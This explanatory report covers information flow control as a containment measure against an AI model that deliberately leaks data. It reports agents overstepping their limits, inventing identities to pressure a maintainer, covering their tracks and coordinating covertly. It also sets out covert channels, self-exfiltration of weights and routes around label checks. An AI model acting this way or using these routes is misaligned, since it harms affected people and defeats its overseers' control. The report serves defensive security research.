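# Information flow control as a containment measure against a deliberately exfiltrating model

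## The threat and the basic concepts

Information flow control (IFC) is a family of security techniques that restrict where data may go after a program has read it. Ordinary access control only decides who may open a file. IFC gives the data a label that records who may read it, and the label stays attached when the data is copied or rewritten. When the program tries to send something out, a component outside the program compares the label with the destination and blocks the transfer if the recipient lacks clearance. Researchers developed IFC for ordinary software, and companies such as Microsoft now apply it to AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as e-mail or a command line.

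Suppose an agent works for a company's finance department. It is allowed to read a confidential document with the upcoming sales figures, because someone wants a summary, and to send messages outside the company, because it answers suppliers' e-mails. Each permission is sensible on its own, but together they let the agent leak the figures. Access control won't prevent this, since the agent is entitled to do both things.

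### Three causes of a leak

The most discussed cause of data leaks by AI agents is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the agent will read. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of an e-mail from an unknown sender whose hidden text directs the agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a version that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants. An attacker opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. The assistant, which has access to both, posts the private material publicly.

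A model can also leak data by mistake, without any attack. In another of Microsoft's examples, a user named Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered e-mails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales numbers. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the numbers but isn't allowed to see them yet. An agent that handles both e-mails together may put Priya's numbers in its reply to Marco.

The third possible cause is that the model intends the leak. In this case it sent the figures out deliberately, without an instruction planted by an outsider and without misunderstanding its task. Guidance for agent developers mostly doesn't address this. Microsoft's rule of thumb, that anything an agent can do for a user can also happen through a mistake or an injection, covers only the other two causes. The Frontier Model Forum mentions agents as insider threats once, in passing.

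Which defences work depends on whether a leak results from injection, a mistake or the model's own intent. Security practitioners use the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating externally. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal to forbid any agent from having all three at once, because an injection attack needs all three. A model that intends to leak data doesn't need the untrusted content. If an agent reads only the company's own vetted documents but can send e-mail, it is well protected against injection but not against its own model. A model that intends to leak data might also look for a tool that someone forgot to put behind the label check, which a model that leaks by mistake would not do.

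Most agent systems have policies that treat the model as trusted. For example, Microsoft's sample rule for posting to a chat channel allows any message composed in a context free of untrusted data, regardless of who is in the channel. This rule is reasonable as a defence against prompt injection.

### The AI control threat model

AI control is a branch of safety research that studies how to use a model safely when nobody has established that it is trustworthy. Its threat model is deliberately pessimistic. People assessing a safeguard assume that the model is working against them, knows how the safeguard works, and can plan over many steps and behave well until misbehaving would help it achieve its goals. They then ask what such a model could accomplish. A *hostile model* is one that deliberately tries to send information where it is not allowed to go and adapts to the safeguards it knows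 about.

This is a design assumption, and making it doesn't require believing that today's models are hostile. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, adopted much the same principle after one of its tests went wrong in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* states, "Good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries."

The reason to assume that a model may be deliberately exfiltrating data is that observation can't rule it out, since such a model has every reason to behave well while it is being watched. A limit on what the model can send works whatever the model intends. The obvious objection is that rules strict enough to contain a malicious model also hinder an honest one, so if the model is never malicious, the operator has given up some of its usefulness for no benefit. This objection is probably right for an agent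 that books meeting rooms. It is much weaker for an agent with access to an AI company's internal systems, where a single successful exfiltration could be impossible to reverse.

### What a hostile model might try to get out

A model with aims of its own might care more about its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, than about the sales figures a competitor would want. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains *self-exfiltration* as a model getting hold of its own weights and running them on external computers, where nobody monitors or controls it. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview lists self-exfiltration as one pathway to harm. It also lists "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model hides inside the company's own systems and so never has to move its weights past the outer boundary.

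A model does not automatically have access to its own weights, which are stored on servers that an agent's tools normally cannot reach. To copy them, the model would need read access to those servers, an outbound connection, and hardware elsewhere to run the copy. The size of the weights also makes theft harder. A trillion parameters at one byte each make a terabyte, which would take roughly 250,000 years to send through a channel that leaks one bit per second. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression makes it easier to smuggle weights out of a data centre, so the raw file size overstates the protection. Even with hundredfold compression, the transfer would still take 2,500 years at that rate, so stealing the weights requires a much faster channel.

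By contrast, a credential such as a 256-bit key would pass through the same one-bit-per-second channel in under five minutes. Agents also tend to be close to credentials, since they need passwords and access tokens to call their tools, and the machines where they work often have other secrets in configuration files. During cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI in 2026, agents reached credentials tied to several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI attributed this to attempts to complete the evaluations.

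Research code falls in between. A coding agent inside an AI company reads training code or the source of the company's monitoring tools as part of its daily work, so it needs only a way to send the code out. A whole repository is large, but the valuable part may be an idea that fits in a paragraph.

Messages to other instances of the same model are an unusual case because they may contain no secrets. One copy needs a place to write that another copy can read, such as a shared repository or a cache. Agents have found such places on their own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board during the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

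### The record up to late 2026

There is plenty of evidence that models take unauthorised actions, but far less that a model has deliberately tried to send protected information to an outsider for reasons of its own. News coverage tends to conflate the two.

One of the best-documented cases is a cybersecurity exercise that UK AISI ran 122 times with seven models. The institute deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters, which was standard practice for such tests at the time. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs as out of bounds.

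In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. All of this came to light through an alert about data leaving a test machine over Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from.

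That wasn't exfiltration, at least in the sense that matters here. UK AISI is clear that no agent broke out of the sandbox, the sealed environment around the test. The agents solved the challenge through a connection that the institute had given them.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the model's motive by rebuilding the situation in simulation. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent carries forward during a long task, adding statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued to attack in every sample, although it generally answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.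 They think the model reasoned its way to whatever conclusion let it finish the assigned task, but concede that such motives are hard to analyse.

These agents' motive is only partly reassuring for containment. They were pursuing a task someone had given them, but they still looked for ways around obstacles and covered their tracks, which is most of what the control threat model assumes. An agent that needs to move a confidential file to finish its job could be just as inventive as one that wants the file out for its own sake. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

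Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of alignment, so the researchers do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, its reasoning included the statement that the tool results were fabricated. Such suspicions make it hard to judge a model by its conduct.

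Other incidents fit the same pattern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly offline exercise to the internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe, but its first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it was not designed to catch a quiet leak through a permitted channel. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that OpenAI models asked to look up public data broke into live systems and took non-public records. Those records left the systems where they belonged, but they moved towards the agent, as part of a lookup that someone had requested.

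The case that looks most like a model sending data home is a small upload attempt by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the Canadian company Cohere described in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* (October 2026). During a test in which the model was supposed to write a malware detection rule, it listed a temporary folder, read the machine's network settings and tried to upload a file to a storage bucket in Beijing. It had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the file held a short placeholder string, the behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a clean re-run of the same prompt produced an ordinary detection rule. Cohere cannot tell whether the attempt was deliberate or a leftover from training, as KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026)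 also notes, and outside researchers lean towards a leftover. A model attempting espionage would presumably have sent something valuable. The upload failed because the sandbox had no route to the outside, which is a cruder control than information flow labels.

None of these accounts describes a model copying out its own weights, or passing its operator's secrets to an outsider, for its own purposes. In separate tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognised a test. As of late 2026, the deliberately exfiltrating model is a design assumption, though models have shown some worrying related behaviour.

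### Labels, joins and the reference monitor

Information flow control (IFC) describes an agent's surroundings in terms of sources and sinks. A *source* is a place where labelled data enters, such as a file or an inbox. A *sink* is a place where data can leave, such as an outgoing e-mail, a web request, or a comment on a public page. A *confidentiality* label records who may read the data, and an *integrity* label records who may have influenced it, often just as "trusted" or "untrusted". Integrity labels are the main defence against prompt injection, which arrives through outside data. A hostile model can try to leak data without any outside influence, so containing it depends mainly on confidentiality labels.

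Suppose the agent reads one file that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read, and then writes a summary of both. A has no right to the second file and D has no right to the first. Only B and C may read the summary:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The general rule depends on ordering labels by strictness. Write L₁ ⊑ L₂ when L₂ is at least as strict as L₁; for sets of readers, this means every reader in L₂ is also in L₁. The *join* of two labels, written L₁ ⊔ L₂, is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. For sets of readers, the join is the intersection. The label {B} would also have been safe for the summary, but it would have excluded C unnecessarily. A *lattice* is an ordering in which any two labels have both a join and a strictest label that is no stricter than either. In the lattice of reader sets, "everyone" is at the bottom and the empty set, which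 allows nobody to read the data, is at the top.

*Taint* is the label that a value gets from its inputs. Taint tracking gives anything computed from x₁, …, xₙ the label L(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ), regardless of how much each input contributed, which nobody could measure reliably for a language model. Whatever the model writes after reading both files therefore gets the label {B, C}, even if it writes only "see you on Tuesday". This is clumsy, but it makes IFC interesting as a defence against a hostile model. A filter that searches outgoing text for secrets has to recognise them, and a clever model can rephrase them. A label computed from the inputs stays the same whether the model quotes the file, translates it or encrypts it.

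A message may go out through a sink only if everyone in the sink's audience S is also in the message's reader set R, or S ⊆ R. A message to B and C passes, but adding D to the recipients blocks it, even though D was entitled to half of the material. In Microsoft's design, a policy engine performs this check before each tool call and can allow the call, block it or refer it to a human.

A checking component is a *reference monitor* if it checks every outgoing action and the program it confines can neither bypass nor alter it. Microsoft relies on something similar when it describes labels that an attacker cannot manipulate and a policy engine independent of the model's judgement. This is fairly safe against an outsider who can only plant text in a web page. A hostile model works from inside the system, with the tools and permissions the operator has given it and any others it can obtain. If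 these include administrator rights on the machine that stores the labels, the component is no longer a reference monitor. Axios reported that the agents that reached OpenAI's internal credentials also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure.

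## Earlier work on untrusted programs and human insiders

Computer scientists studied programs that try to leak data decades before anyone built AI agents. In the early 1970s, many organisations shared large computers and ran software that strangers had written. A borrowed program might do its job correctly and also pass the data to its author. Much of information flow control grew out of this worry, so its early theory assumes a malicious program. The same researchers mostly trusted the people who used the computer. An AI model resembles both the borrowed program and an employee with a security clearance, and some controls designed for each also apply to it.

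### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the problem of ensuring that a program, the "service", can't send a customer's confidential data to the service's owner. Lampson assumes that ordinary access control works, so the service can read only the data the customer gives it, but it may still leak that data. A customer who gets wrong results has evidence against the service's owner, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

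Lampson lists seven ways for a service to leak data. Most crudely, it can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a permanent or temporary file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. More subtly, it can encode information in the amount of the bill that the owner has to receive. It can also signal through file locks, which stop one program from writing a file while another reads it, even when the service has permission only to read. Finally, it can vary how heavily it loads the machine, which another program running at the same time can detect. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson points out that coding techniques can make it reliable as long as the effect isn't zero.

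These leaks fall into three classes. *Storage channels* use anything the operating system stores that one program can change and another can read, including the locks. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. *Covert channels*, such as the load on the machine, were never meant for communication. Later writers often count hidden storage channels as covert too.

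The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical, since even reading a file involves calling the operating system. The alternative is *transitivity*: if a confined program calls another program that the customer doesn't trust, that program must also be confined. The customer has to trust the operating system, and someone has to find and close every channel through it. Lampson doubted that anyone could do this rigorously for even a moderately complex system, although Kemmerer's shared resource matrix later made the search more systematic.

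For an AI agent, transitivity covers every sub-agent, plug-in and code interpreter that receives the data. Each must either have the same restrictions as the agent or be part of the *trusted computing base*, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Lampson also requires a confined program to be memoryless, so that it carries nothing over from one call to the next. An agent that keeps a notes file across customers' sessions fails this requirement.

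For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposes *masking*, in which the caller determines what goes into them. If the customer computes the bill in advance from published prices, the amount contains nothing that the service chose, though the service can still refuse the job. The operating system does the same for covert channels, for instance by slowing the program down to a pace that the customer specified. Masking is much stronger than filtering, because the program decides nothing about what goes out. However, it works only for outputs that the customer can specify beforehand, which excludes a summary that the model has yet to write. Lampson's less demanding fallback for covert channels is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

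### Which channels are cheap to close

In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Lipner replied that the label rules the US military was then developing could deal with storage channels. If the operating system labels every file and checks every write, a borrowed program can't leave data where an uncleared person will find it. Identifying every kind of storage is laborious but feasible, and the checks add little overhead.

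Time is much harder to control, because a program and its author can both perceive it. Lipner suggested giving each program a *virtual time* that depends only on its own activity, so that it can't tell how busy the others are. The weakness is that users also have a sense of time outside the system, as Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* notes. Lipner concluded that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook, 2007, *Confinement*).

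Developers of Multics, an early time-sharing system, saw this in practice. A recollection on the website Multicians describes a channel based on page faults, the delays that occur when a computer has to fetch data from disk. It carried short messages about as fast as e-mail despite the label rules. Closing it would have required extra bookkeeping and disk reads. Closing a similar channel through the processor would have required the scheduler to reserve time for the more secret jobs and leave the processor idle whenever they didn't need it.

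### "No write down"

The best known of the military rules come from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who, like Lipner, worked at the MITRE Corporation. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began by describing a computer mathematically and defining what counts as a compromise. The model that grew out of this work has two main rules. Write L(s) for the label of a running program s and L(o) for the label of a file o, with ⊑ again meaning "at most as strict as":

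s may read o only if L(o) ⊑ L(s)

s may write o only if L(s) ⊑ L(o)

The first rule is "no read up". The second, which its inventors called the star-property, is "no write down". A program running at the Secret level may write to Secret or Top Secret files but not to unclassified ones.

Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, shows why the second rule is necessary. Tom has a private file that Dick may read and Harry may not. Dick is honest, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote. While Dick works, the editor secretly copies Tom's file and gives Harry permission to read the copy. A program that does its advertised job and also does something harmful is called a *Trojan horse*. Under "no write down", the editor can read Tom's Secret file only while running at Secret or above, and then everything it writes is also Secret or above. Harry, who has no clearance, can't open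 the copy, and this protection doesn't depend on inspecting the editor's code or guessing what its author wanted.

This rule applies only to programs. A person with a Secret clearance may still log in at the unclassified level and write an unclassified document, because the security model relies on people with clearances to leave the secrets out. Some programs, called *trusted subjects*, are also exempt. An agent's designer has to decide whether the language model should be exempt too. Microsoft's sample rule for chat channels treats it as exempt, like Dick, but a designer who assumes the model is hostile has to restrict it like the text editor.

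Changing a label can leak information. Under the "high-water mark" rule, a program's new files take the label of the most secret thing it has read so far. Saltzer's informal working paper *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975) pointed out that if less-cleared programs can detect these files, the files' existence becomes a way to communicate. Saltzer thought the star-property avoided the problem and proposed renaming it the "confinement property". Sandhu describes a related case, in which a program with access to secrets raises the label of a public file, and uncleared programs notice that the file has vanished. Taint tracking in today's agents works much like a high-water mark, since the label of the agent's context gets stricter as the agent reads. Uncleared observers therefore shouldn't be able to see the label change.

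Bell and LaPadula also offered a "Basic Security Theorem". Roughly, a system that starts in a secure state and makes only permissible transitions stays secure. In *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985), McLean reversed the star-property, so that programs could copy secrets into public files, and proved the same theorem for the reversed rule. The theorem holds for almost any definition of "secure", including ones that allow leaks. When a vendor advertises an agent framework that "provably" enforces its policy, it is worth checking what the policy allows.

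### Denning's lattice and implicit flows

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) supplied the general theory behind the labels and joins that IFC uses. The labels form a lattice if there are finitely many of them, one is a lowest label for public data, and the permitted flows meet two fairly simple consistency requirements. First, if data may go from a to b and from b to c, it should also be allowed to go directly from a to c, since a program could move it in two steps anyway. Second, if c may receive data from both a and b, it may receive anything computed from the two. A program is then secure if each of its steps is secure.

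Denning also distinguished *explicit flows*, in which a program copies or transforms data into an output, from *implicit flows*, in which the information lies in which action the program took. In this two-line program, a is secret and b is public:

```
b := 1
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

The program never copies a into b, yet anyone who reads b afterwards knows whether a was zero. If a is 7, the assignment on the second line never runs, and b = 1 reveals that a isn't zero. A monitor that watches only the instructions that run can therefore miss the leak.

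One remedy, used in J. S. Fenton's Data Mark Machine, is to label the program's current position as well as its data. When the program enters a branch that depends on a variable, its position takes on that variable's label, and the machine blocks writes to any variable with a less strict label until the branch ends. Another remedy is to check the program before running it. Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* describes a procedure, simple enough to include in most compilers, that can prove that supposedly nonconfidential results don't depend on confidential input.

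Neither method helps much with a language model, since nobody can reliably trace how a secret influenced its wording. But Denning also covers a cruder mechanism that needs no knowledge of the program's insides. Give the whole process a single label p, let it read only data with labels at most as strict as p, and let it write only to places with labels at least as strict. Then any flow from a to b satisfies

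L(a) ⊑ p ⊑ L(b)

whether it is explicit or implicit. This is the part of the classical theory that suits an opaque model best, although its labels are as overcautious as those of taint tracking. Denning expressly excluded covert channels, and Sandhu likewise treats them as an engineering problem outside the lattice, while warning that they can reach several million bits per second if nobody tries to reduce them.

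### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a more demanding definition of security in 1982. According to Purdue University's *Noninterference*, they first separated the model, which describes what a system does, from the policy, which defines what security requires. Their policy, *noninterference*, requires that what secret-level users do has no effect on what uncleared users see.

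To state it formally, let w be any sequence of commands from all users. Let purge(w) be the same sequence after deleting every command from the secret-level users, and let out(w) be what the uncleared users see. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every w,

out(w) = out(purge(w))

For a single program P with a secret input h and a public input l, the usual version compares two runs. If P(h, l) stands for the part of the result that an uncleared observer can see, then for all h₁, h₂ and l,

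P(h₁, l) = P(h₂, l)

The two-line program fails this test because the observer sees 0 when a is 0 and 1 when a is 7. Noninterference doesn't allow any leak, even the one bit that these two lines reveal.

The definition concerns what an observer can learn, so it can cover covert channels if what the observer sees includes things like response times. Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* gives this as the main reason the definition is stronger than the Bell-LaPadula rules. It is weaker in one respect, since it lets an uncleared user copy one secret file to another without reading either.

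Noninterference can also be too strict. Suppose one secret-level user writes a message, another supplies a random key, and the system publishes the message in encrypted form. The published text changes with the message, so the system violates noninterference, even though a good key hides the message completely. A weaker property called *nondeducibility* only requires that an observer can't rule out any secret input, and it accepts this system. But it also accepts the system when 99% of the key is zeros, which leaves most of the message readable. A hostile model that can influence the "random" part of a process could exploit this sort of definition, which is one argument for an all-or-nothing standard.

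Strict models were hard to turn into usable products. In a speech that Purdue University quotes, Denning recalled working on a database called SeaView, which stored several values in the same field at different classifications because the theory demanded it. The lesson was that "security models could lead to dreadful systems that nobody would ever use". Digital, a computer manufacturer, spent years and millions of dollars on a highly secure operating system but cancelled it in February 1990 because expected sales didn't justify the cost.

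### Systems that ran untrusted code on secret data

Later researchers had more success with narrower goals. HiStar, an operating system that Nickolai Zeldovich and colleagues presented in 2006, confines a virus scanner. A scanner has to read all of a user's private files and also needs updates from the internet, so a malicious one could steal data. HiStar gives the scanner a label that lets it read the files but write only where the same label applies. A separate program downloads the updates and can use the network, but it can't read the user's files. Only a wrapper program of about 110 lines may remove the label, which it does to show the user the scan results. The complex scanner is therefore no longer part of the trusted computing base.

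HiStar also avoids a version of the problem that Saltzer noticed, because labels never rise automatically and a running program has to request a change to its own label. Information can still leak through timing and shared hardware. For example, the scanner could affect the speed of the machine, and the update program, which has network access, might detect the change.

Ryoan, which Tyler Hunt and colleagues presented in 2016, is closer to Lampson's original scenario. A user sends secret data, such as a genome or a batch of e-mails, to a service but trusts neither the service's owner nor the computer it runs on. The service runs in a sandbox inside an *enclave*, a region of memory that the processor shields even from the computer's operating system. Once the service has read the secret, the sandbox cuts it off from files and the network. The service processes one request and returns to a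 clean state, so it is memoryless in Lampson's sense. The length of the output depends only on the length of the input, and the processing time is fixed in advance, so neither can carry a message, which is masking in Lampson's 1973 sense. Ryoan leaves hardware channels open, such as the traces that a program leaves in the processor's cache, and researchers have since broken into the type of enclave it uses.

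Both systems return the result to the owner of the data, who is entitled to see it, which makes the problem much easier. The finance agent has to write to suppliers, who have no clearance, and neither HiStar's wrapper nor Ryoan's fixed-length output can detect whether a sentence in the message conveys something about the sales figures.

### Controls on human insiders

Bell and LaPadula trusted people with clearances partly because a computer system cannot stop someone from memorising a secret and leaking it elsewhere. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, gives the example of a financial consultant who leaks information by telephoning the *Wall Street Journal*, and concludes that computer security is largely limited to defending against malicious programs. Controls on people therefore work mainly by limiting what each person learns and making leakers likely to be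 caught.

*Need-to-know* compartments do the first. Military labels combine a level with a set of categories, for instance one per project, and a reader needs every category on the document. Combining documents adds the categories together:

⟨Top Secret, {A}⟩ ⊔ ⟨Secret, {B}⟩ = ⟨Top Secret, {A, B}⟩

Four levels and eight categories allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, although a military lattice that Sandhu describes uses only 21 of them. Compartments limit how much a single leaker can disclose, though they don't prevent leaks. They are at least as useful against a hostile model, which can't leak information that was never in its training data or context.

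The Chinese Wall policy, which David Brewer and Michael Nash formalised in 1989, is flow control designed for human insiders, specifically consultants with competing clients. It groups companies into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks or oil companies. A new consultant may open any bank's files, but after reading Bank A's, the consultant may never open another bank's. The consultant may still open the files of any one oil company.

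Indirect leaks complicate the policy. Suppose John works for Bank A and an oil company, while Jane works for Bank B and the same oil company. A Trojan horse among John's programs could copy Bank A's data into the oil company's files, where Jane would find it. Brewer and Nash block this with a rule so strict that anyone who has read two companies' files can't write anything. Sandhu calls this unacceptable for a consultant with two clients and futile against a dishonest one, since John and Jane can simply talk. Sandhu instead restricts each program John runs to a single client's files, but lets John himself use several programs.

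Sandhu's version suits language models well. An operator can use a fresh run of the model for each client, with no memory of the others, which no consulting firm can do with its staff. The separation holds only if the runs share nothing, not even caches or notes.

David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model dealt more with fraud than with secrecy. Employees can change important records only through approved programs, and *separation of duty* divides a sensitive transaction among several people. If one employee orders goods, another confirms the delivery and a third pays the invoice, theft requires a conspiracy. Lipner designed a lattice with a similar aim, in which nobody may both program applications and use production data. The equivalent for leaks would be to require a second person's approval before a document leaves the company.

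Companies also use *data loss prevention* software, which scans outgoing e-mails and uploads for confidential material such as card numbers or passages from registered documents. It helps prevent careless leaks, but an employee who paraphrases a document will usually get past it. Audit logs are a further safeguard. In Lipner's lattice, every program can add entries to the log, but only system managers can read it. A log doesn't stop the first leak, but it may help investigators identify the person responsible, and knowing this may deter employees.

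### The model as program and as person

Like Harry's text editor, a language model affects the world only through its outputs and tool calls. An operator can in principle check all of them, whereas a person can leak information by telephone. Sandhu's reason for giving up on restraining malicious people therefore doesn't apply to a malicious model, and "no write down" can restrain the model in a way it never restrained a cleared employee. However, people read what the model writes, and a hostile model could try to persuade one of them to carry the information out.

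In other ways a model is more like the employee. Harry had to decide in advance what his editor would steal and how. A model can pick out the one important paragraph in a thousand pages, reword it, and try something else if the first attempt fails. This weakens data loss prevention, but it affects labels much less because they don't depend on phrasing.

Lampson's legitimate channels pose the greatest difficulty. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but an agent's permitted output may be several pages of prose, and the model chooses every word. On the other hand, Lampson's service had an outside owner waiting for the data who knew how to read it. A hostile model may have no such partner, which would make the subtler channels much harder to use, unless the recipient is another copy of the same model.

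### Are misaligned models insiders?

In June 2026, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, proposed treating models explicitly as insiders. Their paper, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, is addressed to the US government, whose agencies now run models on classified networks. They reduce official definitions of insider risk to two elements: authorised access to important resources, and actions that can damage national security, whether intentionally or not. Models on these networks have such access. For the second element, they cite experiments in which models disclosed information without permission, attempted blackmail or sabotage, or tried to copy out their own weights. They caution that such behaviour in adversarial tests doesn't necessarily carry over to deployment.

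They conclude that the insider risk from a model is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by a human. The researchers suggest that the risk from models may even be greater, because existing insider-risk programmes mostly refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so don't cover models. They recommend testing models adversarially in the settings where they will work, monitoring them continuously and blocking misaligned actions promptly, and adding controls that prevent harm even if a model evades both the testing and the monitoring.

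The argument about the gap is convincing. The claim of equivalence is weaker than it sounds, because the official definition includes careless and mistaken insiders, so almost any fallible system with access to secrets would meet it. Similar harm also doesn't imply that similar defences will work. Several of the measures Pistillo and colleagues want to adapt, such as vetting staff and engaging with those who seem to be heading towards a harmful act, were designed for humans.

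Deterrence is the clearest difference between human insiders and models. An employee who leaks risks prison and the loss of a career. A model with long-term aims might want to avoid being shut down or retrained, but that threat would give it a reason to hide misbehaviour as well as a reason to avoid it. Auditing loses much of its preventive value if the prospect of being caught doesn't discourage the culprit, though it still helps the operator find and close the security hole.

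Being able to copy a model makes some controls stronger and others weaker. Testers can put a model through a thousand staged temptations, erase its memory after each one, and apply the result to every copy, which investigators can't do with a job applicant. This would make testing far more informative than human vetting if models didn't so often suspect that they are being tested. A wrong verdict also applies to every copy, and GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has more than 1.3 million users, far more people than any single human insider works for. Copying also weakens separation of duty, because two copies of a hostile model might both approve a leak without communicating, while two dishonest employees have to find each other and risk proposing it.

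Models can also leak data faster than human insiders. Pistillo and colleagues note that some insiders concealed what they were doing for decades, but a slow leak gives investigators time to notice a pattern. An agent can read and send a large collection of files in minutes, so an alert that an analyst reviews the next morning may come too late. For a model, the decisive check has to happen before the data leaves, as it does with a reference monitor. Unlike employers, operators can hold every outgoing message for as long as the check takes, and waiting does little harm when an agent is answering suppliers' e-mails.

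## How agent systems attach and check labels

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), built by Microsoft researchers, checks the labels on every tool call an AI agent proposes before the call runs. The check follows fixed rules, so persuasive wording can't change the result. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present FIDES as a defence against prompt injection. They assume that the user, the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that an attacker can only tamper with outside data and watch the effects of some tool calls.

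Other work on agent security mostly considers human attackers too. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and sorts attackers into outsiders, users, and people with access to the agent's internals.

### One round of the loop

An agent works in a loop. The code around the model sends it the conversation so far, including the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. The model replies with either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a tool, the code runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated conversation back to the model. Since the model can only request a call, the surrounding code can block it before the tool runs.

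FIDES gives every piece of data a label (i, c), where i is for integrity and c is for confidentiality. In the simplest version, i is T (trusted) or U (untrusted) and c is L (public) or H (secret), with T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H. The two parts combine separately:

(i₁, c₁) ⊔ (i₂, c₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, c₁ ⊔ c₂)

This ordering of pairs is a *product lattice*. Its least strict label is (T, L) and its strictest is (U, H). If an agent combines a secret from a trusted database with a public web page of unknown origin, the result is both untrusted and secret:

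(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)

For finer control, c can be a set of permitted readers. One round of the loop then works as follows:

1. A tool returns a result with a label. Whoever connects the tool to the agent writes the code that attaches this label, either to the whole result or to each field separately. For an e-mail, the permitted readers might be the sender and the recipients.
2. The result enters the conversation. If the conversation had the label ℓ and the result has the label ℓᵣ, the conversation now has the label ℓ ⊔ ℓᵣ.
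3. The model reads the conversation and proposes a tool call. The call and all its arguments get the conversation's label, whatever the model wrote.
4. A policy engine compares these labels with the policy for that tool, and either allows the call or blocks it.
5. If the tool runs, its result gets the join of the labels on the call, on the arguments and on everything the tool may have read. Anything the tool writes gets the same label, so saving a secret to a file and reading it back doesn't remove the label.

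When the policy engine blocked a call in Costa and colleagues' tests, it reported this to the planner, which could then try something else.

Taint tracking of this kind is crude. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls more precise tracking through a language model an open challenge and warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels become useless. Some researchers try to estimate which inputs influenced a response, but FIDES mostly avoids the problem by keeping data out of the conversation.

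A lattice also can't express every rule an operator might want. *SPA* (2026) describes systems that keep more detailed records of where data came from and who authorised its use. These systems can express more rules, but their security depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly and completely. FIDES shares part of this problem, because someone still has to decide which policy applies to which tool.

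### The two policies

A policy sets the strictest label that it will accept for a call and for each of its arguments. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, write these limits as π. A call f with arguments a₁, …, aₙ passes if

ℓ_f ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i

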